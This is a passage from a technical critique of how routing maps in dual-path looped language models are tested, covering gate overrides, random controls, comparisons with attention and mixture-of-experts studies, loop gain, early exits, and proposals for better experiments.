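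The rows also allow a comparison that the paper doesn't make. Gates of 1 and 1 mix the paths in the same proportions as gates of 0.5 and 0.5, but double the stream at every layer. The loss is 2.4 to 3.8 nats higher with both gates at 1 than with the even split, so stream gain alone can greatly increase it.

The one-path overrides and the even split all have a stream gain of 1, so differences in loss between them come from the mix. Going from the even split to a single path raises the loss by 1.0 to 2.9 nats. This is better evidence that the mix matters than the full increase of 3.6 to 5.6 nats, part of which may come from the change in stream gain. The even split's own increase of about 2.6 nats is also hard to interpret, because most tokens have small gates in the first five layers, and setting both gates to 0.5 there changes the stream gain as well as removing the differences between tokens.

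Shuffling is a gentler test that keeps the gate values the model produced for a text but assigns them to random tokens in that text. This raises the loss by 0.51 to 0.94 nats, and Frey and colleagues conclude that the decisions for individual tokens carry information beyond the gate's average behavior. This result supports the effect claim better than any other in the table, because the gate values are still ones the model actually uses.

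Math solutions don't appear to depend on correct routing more than trivia or encyclopedia articles do, which weakens the idea that routing matters most for reasoning. Measured in nats, the shuffle raises the loss least on GSM8K. As a share of the original loss, the increase is 23 to 24% on all three datasets.

A shuffle also moves gates between different kinds of token, such as from a comma to a verb. This could raise the loss even if the gates depended only on word class and not on context. The increase in loss shows that it matters which token gets which gates, but it doesn't show how much the model had to compute about each token to set them.

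### Override one kind of token

Frey and colleagues tested particular kinds of token in 18 dual-path models that covered every budget, split and loop count. They forced numbers and symbols, which they call arithmetic tokens, through the wide path by setting the deep gate to 0 and the wide gate to 1. They also forced what they call "function words" (adjectives, adverbs, particles, pronouns and verbs) through the deep path.

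Any forced routing raises a trained model's loss, so each override was compared with the same override on an equal number of random tokens. The excess is the loss under the override minus the loss under this random control.

| Override | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic tokens forced wide | 2.30 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens forced wide | 1.93 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| **Excess for arithmetic tokens** | **+0.37** | **0.00** | **+0.26** |
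| "Function words" forced deep | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Random tokens forced deep | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| **Excess for "function words"** | **+0.02** | **+0.06** | **+0.14** |

Most of the harm comes from forcing tokens at all, whatever their class. On GSM8K, forcing random tokens wide does 84% as much damage as forcing arithmetic tokens wide. For the "function words", the corresponding figures are 87% on WikiText-103, 92% on TriviaQA and 97% on GSM8K. These random controls suggest a more modest conclusion than that of Frey and colleagues, who take the harm as evidence that the routing choices are "functionally necessary" for specific token types.

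The paper's introduction says that forcing arithmetic tokens wide leaves the TriviaQA loss unchanged, and that forcing function words deep hurts TriviaQA but not GSM8K. Both claims are true only of the excess, meaning the increase in loss beyond that from forcing as many random tokens. Forcing function words deep raises the loss by 0.75 nats on GSM8K, slightly more than on TriviaQA. The zero excess for arithmetic tokens on TriviaQA is also weak evidence that numbers there don't need the deep path. Forcing as many random tokens raises the loss by only 0.14 nats on TriviaQA, compared with 1.93 on GSM8K, probably because trivia questions contain few numbers and symbols to override.

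On WikiText-103, forcing arithmetic tokens wide does 63% more damage than forcing random tokens wide, compared with 19% more on GSM8K. Numbers in encyclopedia articles are mostly dates and quantities, which the model has no way to calculate. The sensitivity of numbers and symbols to this override is therefore not specific to arithmetic, and may have little to do with it.

The excess could be too small if Frey and colleagues drew the random tokens from the whole text, because some of those tokens would be arithmetic too. Suppose that 40% of the tokens in a GSM8K text, and so 40% of the control, are arithmetic, and that the loss increases from forcing each token add up. Forcing the same number of non-arithmetic tokens would then raise the loss by about 1.68 nats rather than 1.93, and the difference between arithmetic and non-arithmetic tokens would be 0.62 nats.

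The measured effect could also be too large, because the control matches the number of tokens but not how far the override moves their gates. Symbols have some of the highest deep shares, so forcing them wide usually changes their gates more than a typical token's. A larger change would increase the loss more even if all tokens were equally sensitive.

The override also changes stream gain by different amounts for different tokens. A token with gates of 0.2 and 0.2 has a gain of 0.4. Forcing the gates to 1 and 0 raises the gain to 1, which is 2.5 times as high. After five such layers in a row, the token's original vector would be about 98 times as long as it would be with the learned gates. If arithmetic tokens tend to have lower gains than random tokens, some or all of their excess could come from this scaling rather than from the missing loops.

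Frey and colleagues report what happens when arithmetic tokens go wide and "function words" go deep, but not the reverse, which also matters. Numbers might be fragile under any override, for instance because later tokens copy them exactly and a slightly wrong vector ruins the copy. Suppose that forcing arithmetic tokens deep also raised the loss by 0.35 nats more than forcing random tokens deep. General fragility would then explain all but 0.02 nats of the 0.37-nat excess from forcing them wide. If forcing them deep instead raised the loss less than forcing random tokens deep, that would be good evidence for a link between arithmetic tokens and the deep path.

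The statistics support a consistent difference, but the evidence is stronger for arithmetic tokens than for "function words". Frey and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the excesses across the 18 models tend to fall on one side of zero. Both nonzero results for arithmetic tokens have p-values below 0.001, while they report the two for "function words" only as below 0.05. With six comparisons in the table, a common correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, which the function-word results may not meet. The test also assumes the models are independent, although they share an architecture and training data.

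Averaging over the 18 models hides differences that could help test what causes the damage. In four of them, the wide path's feed-forward network is no wider than the deep path's, so forcing tokens onto the wide path doesn't give them more capacity there. If the missing loops cause the damage, the excess should be larger in models with four loops than in models with two. The raw results needed to check this already exist.

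### The earlier argument over attention weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a dispute about attention with a very similar test. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that assign an attention weight to each word of a text and then give an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative review, the network put heavy weight on the word "waste", yet shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

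They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as possible. They argued that if a heat-map that highlights "waste" and one that highlights "was" go with the same answer, neither can be taken to show why the network gave it. One exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital records, where shuffling the weights often changed the answer for patients who had it, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

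Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the network computes its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the model. Replacing the weights by hand breaks that link, so the altered network is no longer the original model. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one, so the original weights can still be meaningful even if other weights produce the same output.

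In one of several tests of their own, they trained networks with equal weights on every word. On a news classification task, these networks scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention, so results on that task could not support conclusions about attention. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained complete networks to match the original network's outputs while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ from the original's as much as those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately.

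Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights also did better than the alternatives on both sets of film reviews, but not on a task about types of anemia. So the original weights usually contained information about which words mattered, even where other weights could produce the same answers.

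The dual-path shuffle resembles Jain and Wallace's first test but gives the opposite result. Shuffling the gates clearly raises the loss, so the dual-path map passes a test that attention maps often failed. The difference comes partly from what the two tests measure. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a classifier that reduces a 179-word review to one number can reach the same answer in many ways. A language model has to spread probability over about 50,000 possible tokens, so it is much harder to change its internals without affecting the loss.

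The objection about broken links is also stronger against the dual-path results, because shuffling raised the loss there and the broken link itself may have caused the increase. Jain and Wallace's shuffling of weights had little effect, so breaking the link evidently did little harm in their case.

Later work shows that the outcome depends on training as well as design. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) compared attention networks trained in different ways on a two-topic newsgroup task. Two scored 90.9 and 91.5 with their learned weights. Shuffling those weights lowered the score by 14 points in one network and by 66 in the other, which had an additional word-prediction objective. The loss from overriding the gates therefore measures how much one trained model relies on them, and another model with similar accuracy may rely on them far less. The task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights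 as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks with alternative attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce them.

### What tests of expert routers add

Researchers studying mixture-of-experts models have recently moved from recording which experts a router picks to changing the picks. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested six groups of experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. The router favored each group for one kind of text, such as math, code or Arabic. They wrote down what each group should do before running any test, then blocked each group's 16 experts in every layer and compared the damage with that from blocking 16 random experts.

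They also required each group to be selective, meaning that blocking it could damage any other kind of text at most one third as much as the group's own kind. Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Blocking it raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic, and the largest increase on other text was 0.43 nats, on English. The math group looked selective when they measured the probability of correct solutions. But when they scored answers instead, blocking it hurt performance on general reasoning questions almost as much as on math, although those tests used only 25 and 80 questions.

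The result of the dual-path class test also depends on how damage is measured. If the claim is that calculation in particular needs the deep path, WikiText-103 counts as the other kind of text. Forcing arithmetic tokens onto the wide path raises loss by 0.67 nats on WikiText-103 and 2.30 on GSM8K. The ratio of this total damage is 29%, which passes. The excess over forcing random tokens is 0.26 nats on WikiText-103 and 0.37 on GSM8K, a ratio of 70%, which fails. The excess is the better measure because total damage depends heavily on how many numbers and symbols each dataset contains.

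Heavy use of an expert was a poor guide to its importance. When Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts that the router used most widely across all kinds of text, accuracy on a broad exam fell by only about 0.11. They also cite *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) for the finding that no measure of how a router uses its experts predicts the damage from removing them. A high deep share might be an equally poor predictor of what would happen without the deep path.

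Other studies have found that individual experts do have specific effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, switching off one expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) wrote new prompts to match labels describing what each expert responds to. The experts usually ranked among the top contributors to the predicted word on their own prompts, and had almost no influence on prompts written for other experts. But that lack of influence mostly reflects routing, because in 80% of cases the router didn't select the experts for those other prompts, and an expert that doesn't run can't contribute.

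Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested whether routers choose experts well. For one token and one layer at a time, they replaced the chosen experts with 32 other sets of the same size and recorded the probability of the next token in a solution known to be correct. They tested the last layer of a Qwen model on hard math problems. The alternative routes predicted about 79% of tokens with high confidence. On those tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 about half the time, but the alternatives were nearly as good. On the hardest 7% of tokens, the router's choice was best only 0.8% of the time, less often than a random pick would be. The best alternative raised the probability of the correct token from 40% to 61%.

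Some of that gap comes from hindsight, because the best of 33 noisy options will beat a typical one even if nobody could have known which to pick. On hard tokens, the router's choice was about average, landing in the top ten 37% of the time, close to the 30% expected by chance. Part of the gap seems avoidable, since retraining only the last layer's router improved results on competition problems.

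Yoon and colleagues attribute the failure to how these routers learn. Experts that the router doesn't select never run, so training provides no information about whether one of them would have done better. Dual-path gates get this information because both paths always run, so they may route hard tokens better. The advantage is smaller for gates with values near 0 or 1, which are common in the last six layers, because the gradient through a sigmoid shrinks at both ends.

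### A better sequence of overrides

A researcher can change the mix without touching the stream gain by changing only the ratio g_d / (g_d + g_w).

Swapping a token's deep and wide gates changes the mix without changing the gain. If the deep gate is 0.6 and the wide gate is 0.3, they become 0.3 and 0.6, so the gain stays at 0.9 and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.33. If the loss rises, the mix affects predictions. If it barely rises even where the two gates differ a lot, changes in stream gain probably caused much of the damage in the published overrides. A researcher should also record the length of the combined update, because the swap can change it. For example, if the deep and wide updates have lengths of 2 and 8 and are at right angles, the swap increases the combined length from 2.68 to 4.84.

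**Shuffling only the ratio** would test whether the model depends on giving particular mixes to particular tokens. Each token keeps its own gain and takes the ratio of another token in the same layer, whereas the published shuffle moved both. If the loss rises by nearly as much as the 0.51 to 0.94 nats reported, the model does depend on those mixes. If the loss barely rises, the published increase came mainly from putting gains on the wrong tokens, and a map of the deep share would leave out the part of the gate that most affects the loss. Shuffling the gains while keeping the ratios would confirm this.

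Some exchanges are impossible. A token with a gain of 1.6 can't take a ratio of 0.9, because its deep gate would have to be 1.44 and a sigmoid can't exceed 1. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) faced a similar limit when exchanging values that set how strongly a layer writes to the stream, so it paired tokens at random and exchanged their values only if both new values were allowed.

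**Shuffling within word class and layer** swaps ratios between tokens of the same class in the same layer, such as a comma and another punctuation mark, or two verbs. If the loss still rises, the gates use something more specific than word class. Otherwise, word class accounts for most of the map's effect on the output. A stricter version swaps ratios only between occurrences of the same vocabulary entry, so any remaining increase in loss must come from context or position.

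Statisticians have a related reason to restrict shuffles. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) showed that shuffling one input of a model creates combinations that never occur in real data, and that the model's errors on them can make the input look more important than it is. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose alternatives for the same reason in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. Giving a comma a verb's gates creates one of these unrealistic combinations. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that shuffling within groups understates an input's importance when the groups largely determine its value. If all commas have nearly the same ratio, exchanging their ratios changes almost nothing, so a small increase in loss is little evidence about whether the ratio matters. Researchers should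 therefore report how much the shuffle changed the ratios on average, along with the increase in loss.

**Cross word class with direction.** This supplies the missing half of the class test. Shift the ratios of arithmetic tokens toward the wide path in one run and toward the deep path in another, by the same amount and with the gain unchanged. Do the same with verbs, and with random tokens that belong to neither class. The useful number is

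(arithmetic wide − random wide) − (arithmetic deep − random deep)

where each term is the rise in loss. A value well above zero means that arithmetic tokens suffer especially from losing the deep path. If both brackets are positive and about equal, the tokens are simply fragile. The loss at the shifted tokens should be reported separately from the loss elsewhere, because a damaged vector at "7" can also spoil a later prediction that copies it.

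**Small changes are safer.** Forcing a gate to 0 or 1 can push the model into states it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common ways of editing a model's internal vectors do this. Some of the resulting changes are harmless. Others activate parts of the network that normally stay inactive, and can produce the expected behavior for the wrong reason. Shifting the ratio from 0.40 to 0.45 is much less likely to cause these problems than raising it to 1.

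Testing several step sizes is better than testing one. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to a router and found that the model's original top prediction fell steadily in rank. If the dual-path loss instead stays flat and then jumps, large overrides probably break something that small ones leave intact. A researcher could make steps comparable across layers by scaling them to the spread of each layer's gate values, much as *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) did with an expert router's scores.

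Changing the router in only one layer may understate the effect of routing. In *RouteVerify* (2026), changing one layer's router had weak effects, while changing all the routers had larger effects in all nine models tested. So a small effect from changing the router in layer 12 of a dual-path model would not show that the map as a whole has little effect.

Changing a gate in layer 6 changes the vector leaving that layer, which may also alter the gates in layers 7 to 16. Those later gates could compensate for the change or amplify it. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) found that changing some expert choices altered at least one later choice in 91.5% of cases in a Qwen model and 83.5% in a Gemma model. Estimates based on very small changes missed part of the effect, because an expert router can switch abruptly from one expert to another. Dual-path gates change smoothly,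 so small steps should work better for them. Running each test twice, once with later gates free to change and once with them fixed at their original values, would separate the direct effect of a change from the effect of the rerouting it causes.

Small changes to the gates can also show whether the router uses the deep path too much or too little for a class of tokens. Training adjusts the gates to lower the average loss, so in a well-trained model, shifting a whole layer slightly toward either path should improve the loss on ordinary text little or not at all. If shifting only the number tokens toward the deep path reliably lowered the loss, the router would be using that path too little for them, even if the map already showed them using it heavily.

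## Compare the map with how much each token gains from more loops

To test whether depth goes to the tokens that benefit from it (the need claim), a researcher has to measure that benefit independently of the gate.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the fall in the loss on one prediction when the model runs all K of its loops instead of one:

loop gain at position t = (loss on token t+1 with one loop) − (loss on token t+1 with K loops)

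A gain of 0.69 nats means that the extra loops doubled the probability of the correct token. A negative gain means that they lowered it. To compare loop gain with a map, a researcher would:

1. run the trained model on a text with one loop in every deep path, then with two, and so on up to K, always feeding it the real text and not its own output;
2. record the loss on every token in each run and calculate the gains;
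3. record each token's deep share and expected loop count in the ordinary run;
4. check whether those two numbers predict the gain among tokens of the same class, at similar positions and with similar surprisal.

Surprisal matters because a token that the model already predicts almost perfectly after one loop has little left to gain. But the surprisal shouldn't come from either of the runs that define the gain. If the loss with K loops is low by luck, the gain is high for the same reason, and surprisal and gain will seem related even if they aren't. Using the loss on the same token from a separate model, such as the wide-only control, avoids this problem.

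The block's design also produces part of any correlation between deep share and loop gain. Cutting the loops replaces the deep path's blended result with the result of its first loop, and the deep gate scales the difference. In the worked example of the dual-path block, one entry of the vector was 1.2 after the first loop and 1.48 in the blend. Cutting to one loop changes that entry in the layer's output by 0.17 if the deep gate is 0.6, but by only 0.03 if it is 0.1. Tokens with high deep gates would therefore tend to lose more even with randomly assigned gates. The same is true of tokens with a high expected loop count.

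A model with no gates between paths, such as the four-loop control, would give a cleaner measure. If the need claim is right, the tokens that gain most from loops in the control should have a high deep share in the dual-path model. The match would not be perfect, because the control has no wide path and its loops may compute some of what a wide path would.

Running one loop everywhere also degrades the vectors that later positions read, so a token's loss partly reflects the loops removed at earlier positions. Cutting the loops at only one position, and recording the loss there and at later positions separately, would show how much of the benefit stays at that token. This takes a separate run for each position, which is practical for a few hundred tokens.

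### A map that correlates with gain and still misleads

The numbers in this example are invented. Losses are in nats, and the deep share is an average over layers.

| Input token | Token to predict | Deep share | Loss, one loop | Loss, four loops | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| = | 42 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| × | 7 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| , | so | 0.50 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| made | a | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
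| many | eggs | 0.30 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| it | holds | 0.20 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Deep share and loop gain have a correlation of 0.58 across all six tokens, but only because symbols have both higher shares and higher gains than words. Among the three symbols, the gain falls as the deep share rises, and the same is true among the three words, so the overall correlation is weak evidence for the need claim. A crude rule that gave every symbol a share of 0.6 and every word a share of 0.3 would correlate better with loop gain than the map does, at 0.90.

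### The dual-path model with fewer loops

Frey and colleagues also took the model whose gates they had overridden and forced it to run between one and ten loops. The table shows the increase over its normal loss.

| Loops | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.44 | +1.65 | +1.82 |
| 2 | +0.52 | +0.57 | +0.82 |
| 3 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 4 (as trained) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
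| 10 | +0.29 | +0.25 | +0.13 |

Most of the reduction in loss from extra loops comes from the second and third. On GSM8K, the second loop lowers the loss by 0.93 nats, the third by 0.44, and the fourth by only 0.07.

These averages allow a rough test of the need claim across tasks. In the late layers, the text after "Answer" has a higher deep share in GSM8K than in TriviaQA, so if the claim holds, removing the loops should increase the loss more on GSM8K. The loss on GSM8K increases the least of the three datasets in nats, but the most as a percentage of the normal loss, at 67% compared with 60% on WikiText-103 and 40% on TriviaQA.

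Neither scale settles the comparison. A change of one nat always corresponds to the same factor in probability, so cutting to one loop divides the typical probability of the correct token by 4.2 on GSM8K and by 5.2 on TriviaQA. But the loops had less to improve on GSM8K, which is much easier to predict. Its loss with one loop is 3.59 nats, lower than TriviaQA's with all four. Percentages have the opposite fault of exaggerating changes where the loss is already small. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 nats is a 100% increase, but it lowers the probability of the correct token only from 99% to 98%. GSM8K probably has many such tokens, such as the brackets that close a calculation.

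Both scales also average over whole texts. Most tokens in a TriviaQA text belong to the question, so its average mainly measures how well the model predicts the wording of questions rather than how well it recalls answers. A fair comparison would need the loss on each token, which Frey and colleagues don't report.

A bigger problem is that the model never ran with one loop in training, so its later layers and gates learned to work with the results of four. The wide-only control, which makes one pass per layer, gives an idea of how much this matters. On WikiText-103, it is only about 0.02 nats per token (0.007 bits per byte) worse than the dual-path model. Cutting the dual-path model to one loop makes it 1.82 nats worse on the same dataset. Similarly, a dual-path model trained with two loops is about 0.02 nats worse than the one trained with four, while cutting the four-loop model to two makes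 it 0.82 nats worse.

The models trained with fewer loops also have larger feed-forward networks and more parameters, so they differ from the truncated model in more than loop count. Even so, the contrast suggests that most of the damage from truncation comes from how this model learned to divide computation among its loops, rather than from how many loops the text requires.

Running too many loops also takes the model outside its training. The dual-path block has a learned gain for each of its four loops, but none for a fifth. In a more extreme case, *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) repeated blocks of layers three times in Gemma2-2B, an ordinary model that had never looped. Every choice of layers lowered the model's score on a commonsense test, in some cases almost to the level of guessing.

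### Reading a prediction after every loop

Some looped models learn to make usable predictions at many depths, which makes loop gain easier to interpret. Ouro's training scores the prediction after every loop, while Huginn and a third model, Parcae, are trained with random numbers of loops. In *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues at Apple (2026) decoded predictions after each loop from these models and a looped version of Qwen3. Averaged over seven multiple-choice tests, the predictions after one loop scored 4.0 to 23.7 points below the final predictions.

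Predictions change most in the early loops. For Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence between the current and final predictions is 0.71 bits after the first pass and 0.013 after the third. Huginn's answer differs from its final one on 51% of the questions in a science test after the first step and on 7% after the sixteenth. Halving the usual number of loops lowered the average score by at most 1.3 points in the models tested this way.

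Their method, LoopCD, uses the difference between early and late predictions to improve the output. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. LoopCD extends the change that the loops made:

new logit = final logit + ω · (final logit − first-loop logit)

If a token's logit rises from 2 to 3 over the loops and ω is 0.5, LoopCD raises it to 3.5. With ω adjusted to the model's uncertainty at each token, LoopCD increased the score of Ouro's larger reasoning model on a 2024 math competition from 62% to 73%, with no further training. On the science test, nearly all the benefit came from questions on which the model was uncertain. With a fixed ω of 0.5, scores improved by 6 to 13 points on the fifth of questions where the model was least confident, and by at most 0.4 points on the fifth where it was most confident.

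Liu and colleagues also split the change in the logits into two parts. One scales up all the logits by the same factor, which makes the model more confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. The other changes the ranking, and by itself it produced all of the improvement on a sentence-completion test. Loop gain includes both parts, so a token can gain half a nat because the loops led to a better answer or because they made the model more confident in an answer it already had. Recording whether the top prediction changed, along with the gain, helps distinguish these cases.

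In many looped models, loops after the first seldom change a token's top prediction. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) tracked the top prediction of eight models through every loop while they wrote answers. In six of them, 76 to 89% of tokens had their final top prediction after one loop, and 73 to 88% of the total change in the probabilities came after that point. Huginn was the exception: only 33% of its tokens had settled after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops for 90% to settle.

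After a position's prediction settles, the remaining loops may still help other positions. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) studied small models that solve an artificial task one position at a time, with the answer at position k appearing at loop k. Freezing each position as soon as its answer appeared lowered accuracy to between 4 and 6%. Freezing it four loops later did no harm, so the answer was readable from the position's vector before the vector was ready for other positions to use.

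### When later loops undo correct work

More loops can also make a prediction worse. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) call this latent overthinking in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*. They ran a 7-million-parameter looped model on very hard Sudoku puzzles for 72 rounds. Its accuracy peaked at 62.2% and then fell to 58.1%. Of the cells it had filled correctly by round 36, it later changed 20.9% to a wrong value at least once. It also lost 19.7% of its complete solutions within 36 rounds of finding them.

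They trace the problem to the way each loop replaces the vector from the one before. Their alternative, InfiLoop, moves the vector only part of the way:

new state = old state + γ · (proposed state − old state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on learned scores for the current and earlier proposals. With this change, the model made only 2.4% of correct cells wrong, and every puzzle it had solved stayed solved. Li and colleagues found that γ was low while the model was still searching, rose for the update that completed the solution, and then fell again. The need claim requires this kind of link between a learned step size and useful work, but the link was found in a setting where every cell has one right answer. Nobody has shown that language models lose correct work at the same rate.

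More loops do spoil some correct predictions. Olszowiec and colleagues compared the first and last loops on prompt tokens, where the correct next token is known. In Ouro's smaller reasoning model, the loops corrected 7.0% of the predictions and spoiled 9.1%. This may matter little in practice, because developers tune reasoning models to write good answers, not to predict the wording of questions. In *SanSi* (2026), a looped decision model with eight loops did better, permanently correcting 20.0% of the answers to 9,645 test questions and permanently spoiling 6.5%.

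The harm partly comes from training. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, models that learned to answer at loop 32 were always right there but kept only 22% of their answers at loop 64. When training scored one randomly chosen position in each example instead of always the last, they kept 99.8%.

*Think-at-Hard* (2025) estimates how much a model could gain from a perfect choice of which tokens get a second pass. It gave a token a second pass only if a reference model had predicted the next token wrongly on the first. This skipped the second pass for 81 to 88% of tokens and raised accuracy by 2.1%, because correct predictions were not revised. The rule depends on the right answer, so a working model can't use it, but it gives a way to judge which tokens need another pass without relying on the gate. A routing map could be tested similarly by checking whether the tokens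 given the most loops are the ones the model gets wrong after one loop and right after four.

### Do exits follow difficulty?

Huginn and Ouro have rules for stopping the loop. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) recorded when every token exited in both models on instructions, chat conversations and scientific papers. At a given threshold, the spread of exits was much the same in all three, although we might expect later exits on harder text. The rules could still make sensible choices within each text, since any kind of writing mixes easy and hard tokens.

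Olszowiec and colleagues varied difficulty within one kind of task. In all eight models, the top prediction changed about as many times on the hardest level of a set of math problems as on the easiest. In Huginn, though, changes per token rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the numbers in arithmetic problems grew from one digit to three. Ouro's exit gate fired three to four loops after the top prediction had settled, so it is a poor guide to when the model reached its answer.

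The gate doesn't save any computation in the released version of Ouro either. The design allows early stopping, but Pagadala (2026) points out in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* that the public code runs every loop and then uses the gate to pick which result to read. Pagadala used the gate to make one stopping decision per question and compared it with a small classifier trained on signals from the loops. The classifier saved more loops than the gate when the rule for setting thresholds was strict about lost accuracy, but fewer when the rule was looser. The classifier did no better than an untrained measure of how much the prediction had changed since the previous loop. Whether a gate appears to track need can therefore depend on the threshold, and the gate should at least beat a simple measure of change.

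Random assignment is another useful baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that Ouro's larger reasoning model solved 18% of a set of questions with one loop and 70% with four. The paper then compares using the exit gate to choose which questions get more loops with assigning the same mix of depths at random. The gate did no better than random, except for one small lead on 50 questions. Zhu and colleagues found that their gate beat a fixed depth, but that comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a good mix of depths from the benefit of giving each token the right depth.

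In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), models with learned gates stopped later on harder examples, which is evidence in the gate's favor. But their predictions at early loops were often worse than those of models trained with a fixed distribution of exits, and more of their improvement came in later loops. Training with a gate can therefore change how much the later loops improve predictions. An example may need four loops in one model and only two in another because the first model learned to make more of its improvement in later loops.

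### Depth in ordinary models

Ordinary transformers have no loops, but researchers have tested whether they use more of their layers on harder inputs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that they don't. Experiments that changed the vectors inside trained models showed that layers in the second half hardly build on results from earlier ones, however complex the input was. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found about the same effective depth on everyday sentence completion, GSM8K and competition math. It also found that models trained to write long chains of thought did not use more depth per token than the models they were trained from.

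Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, got a partly different answer with a more controlled task. They wrote short family stories that end in a sentence such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", where the next token is the relationship. They varied the difficulty by changing the number of links, from 2 to 10, in the chain of relationships connecting the two people. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer became readable a few layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task made the pattern clearer, especially when the training was not designed to preserve their general language ability.

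The earlier studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues looked at the one token where the model has to combine the links. If only a few tokens in a long solution need extra depth, an average over the whole solution can hide them, and the dual-path averages on GSM8K may do so too.

### The same number for different work

Even a map that matched loop gain perfectly would not show what the loops compute. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that each loop often repeats the stages that an ordinary model goes through once from first layer to last. Olszowiec and colleagues found that attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, keep the same roles from loop to loop in all eight models. This suggests that the loops refine a draft more than they carry out a series of distinct steps. Olszowiec and colleagues also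 cite *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), which decoded Huginn's vectors after each block of layers and found no clear chain of intermediate results.

Loops can carry out distinct steps when the task demands it. In an artificial task, *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* replaced the vector at position k and loop k with one from another input. Every later position then continued that other input exactly, in all 237 pairs tested in each of ten models. This shows what the vector contained and that later steps used it, which measuring its size or timing could not show.

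The benefit of looping may also come from repeating only part of each layer. *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models* (2026) repeated only the part that moves information between positions, ran the feed-forward network once, and kept the benefits of looping. The deep share doesn't separate that part from the feed-forward network.

Suppose two tokens have the same deep share, expected loop count and loop gain. At one, the loops may carry a quantity through a chain of sentences to the position where it is used. At the other, they may only raise the probability of a word that was already the top choice after the first loop. A correct map gives both tokens the same color because it shows how much processing each token gets, not what that processing does.

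## Repeat the training and compare with fixed routing rules

Even if a map tracks loop gain in one trained model, a second training run might produce a different map. A model trained with a fixed routing rule that ignores the tokens might also predict the text just as well. Checking either possibility takes new training runs, because overriding the gates of a finished model can't show what the model would have learned without them.

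### Which results come from more than one model

A training run starts from random weights and processes its texts in random order. A number called the seed usually fixes both, so different seeds produce different models of the same design. Frey and colleagues repeated only some of their results across seeds or designs.

| Result | Models behind it |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark scores, revised version | Three seeds of each design |
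| Deep share by layer | Several, with different splits and loop counts |
| Overrides of one kind of token | 18, covering every budget, split and loop count |
| Deep share by word class | One, with an even split and four loops |
| GSM8K compared with TriviaQA | One, with an even split and four loops |
| Overrides of every gate | One, with the 80M budget, an even split and four loops |

The 18 models appear to be single runs of 18 different designs. They show that the sensitivity of arithmetic tokens isn't limited to one design, but they can't show how much it would vary between two runs of the same design. The word-class order held across three sets of text, but the same model processed all three. A word class's pattern can differ between models, as it did for numerals in Logan's two looped models, although those also differed in size and training data.

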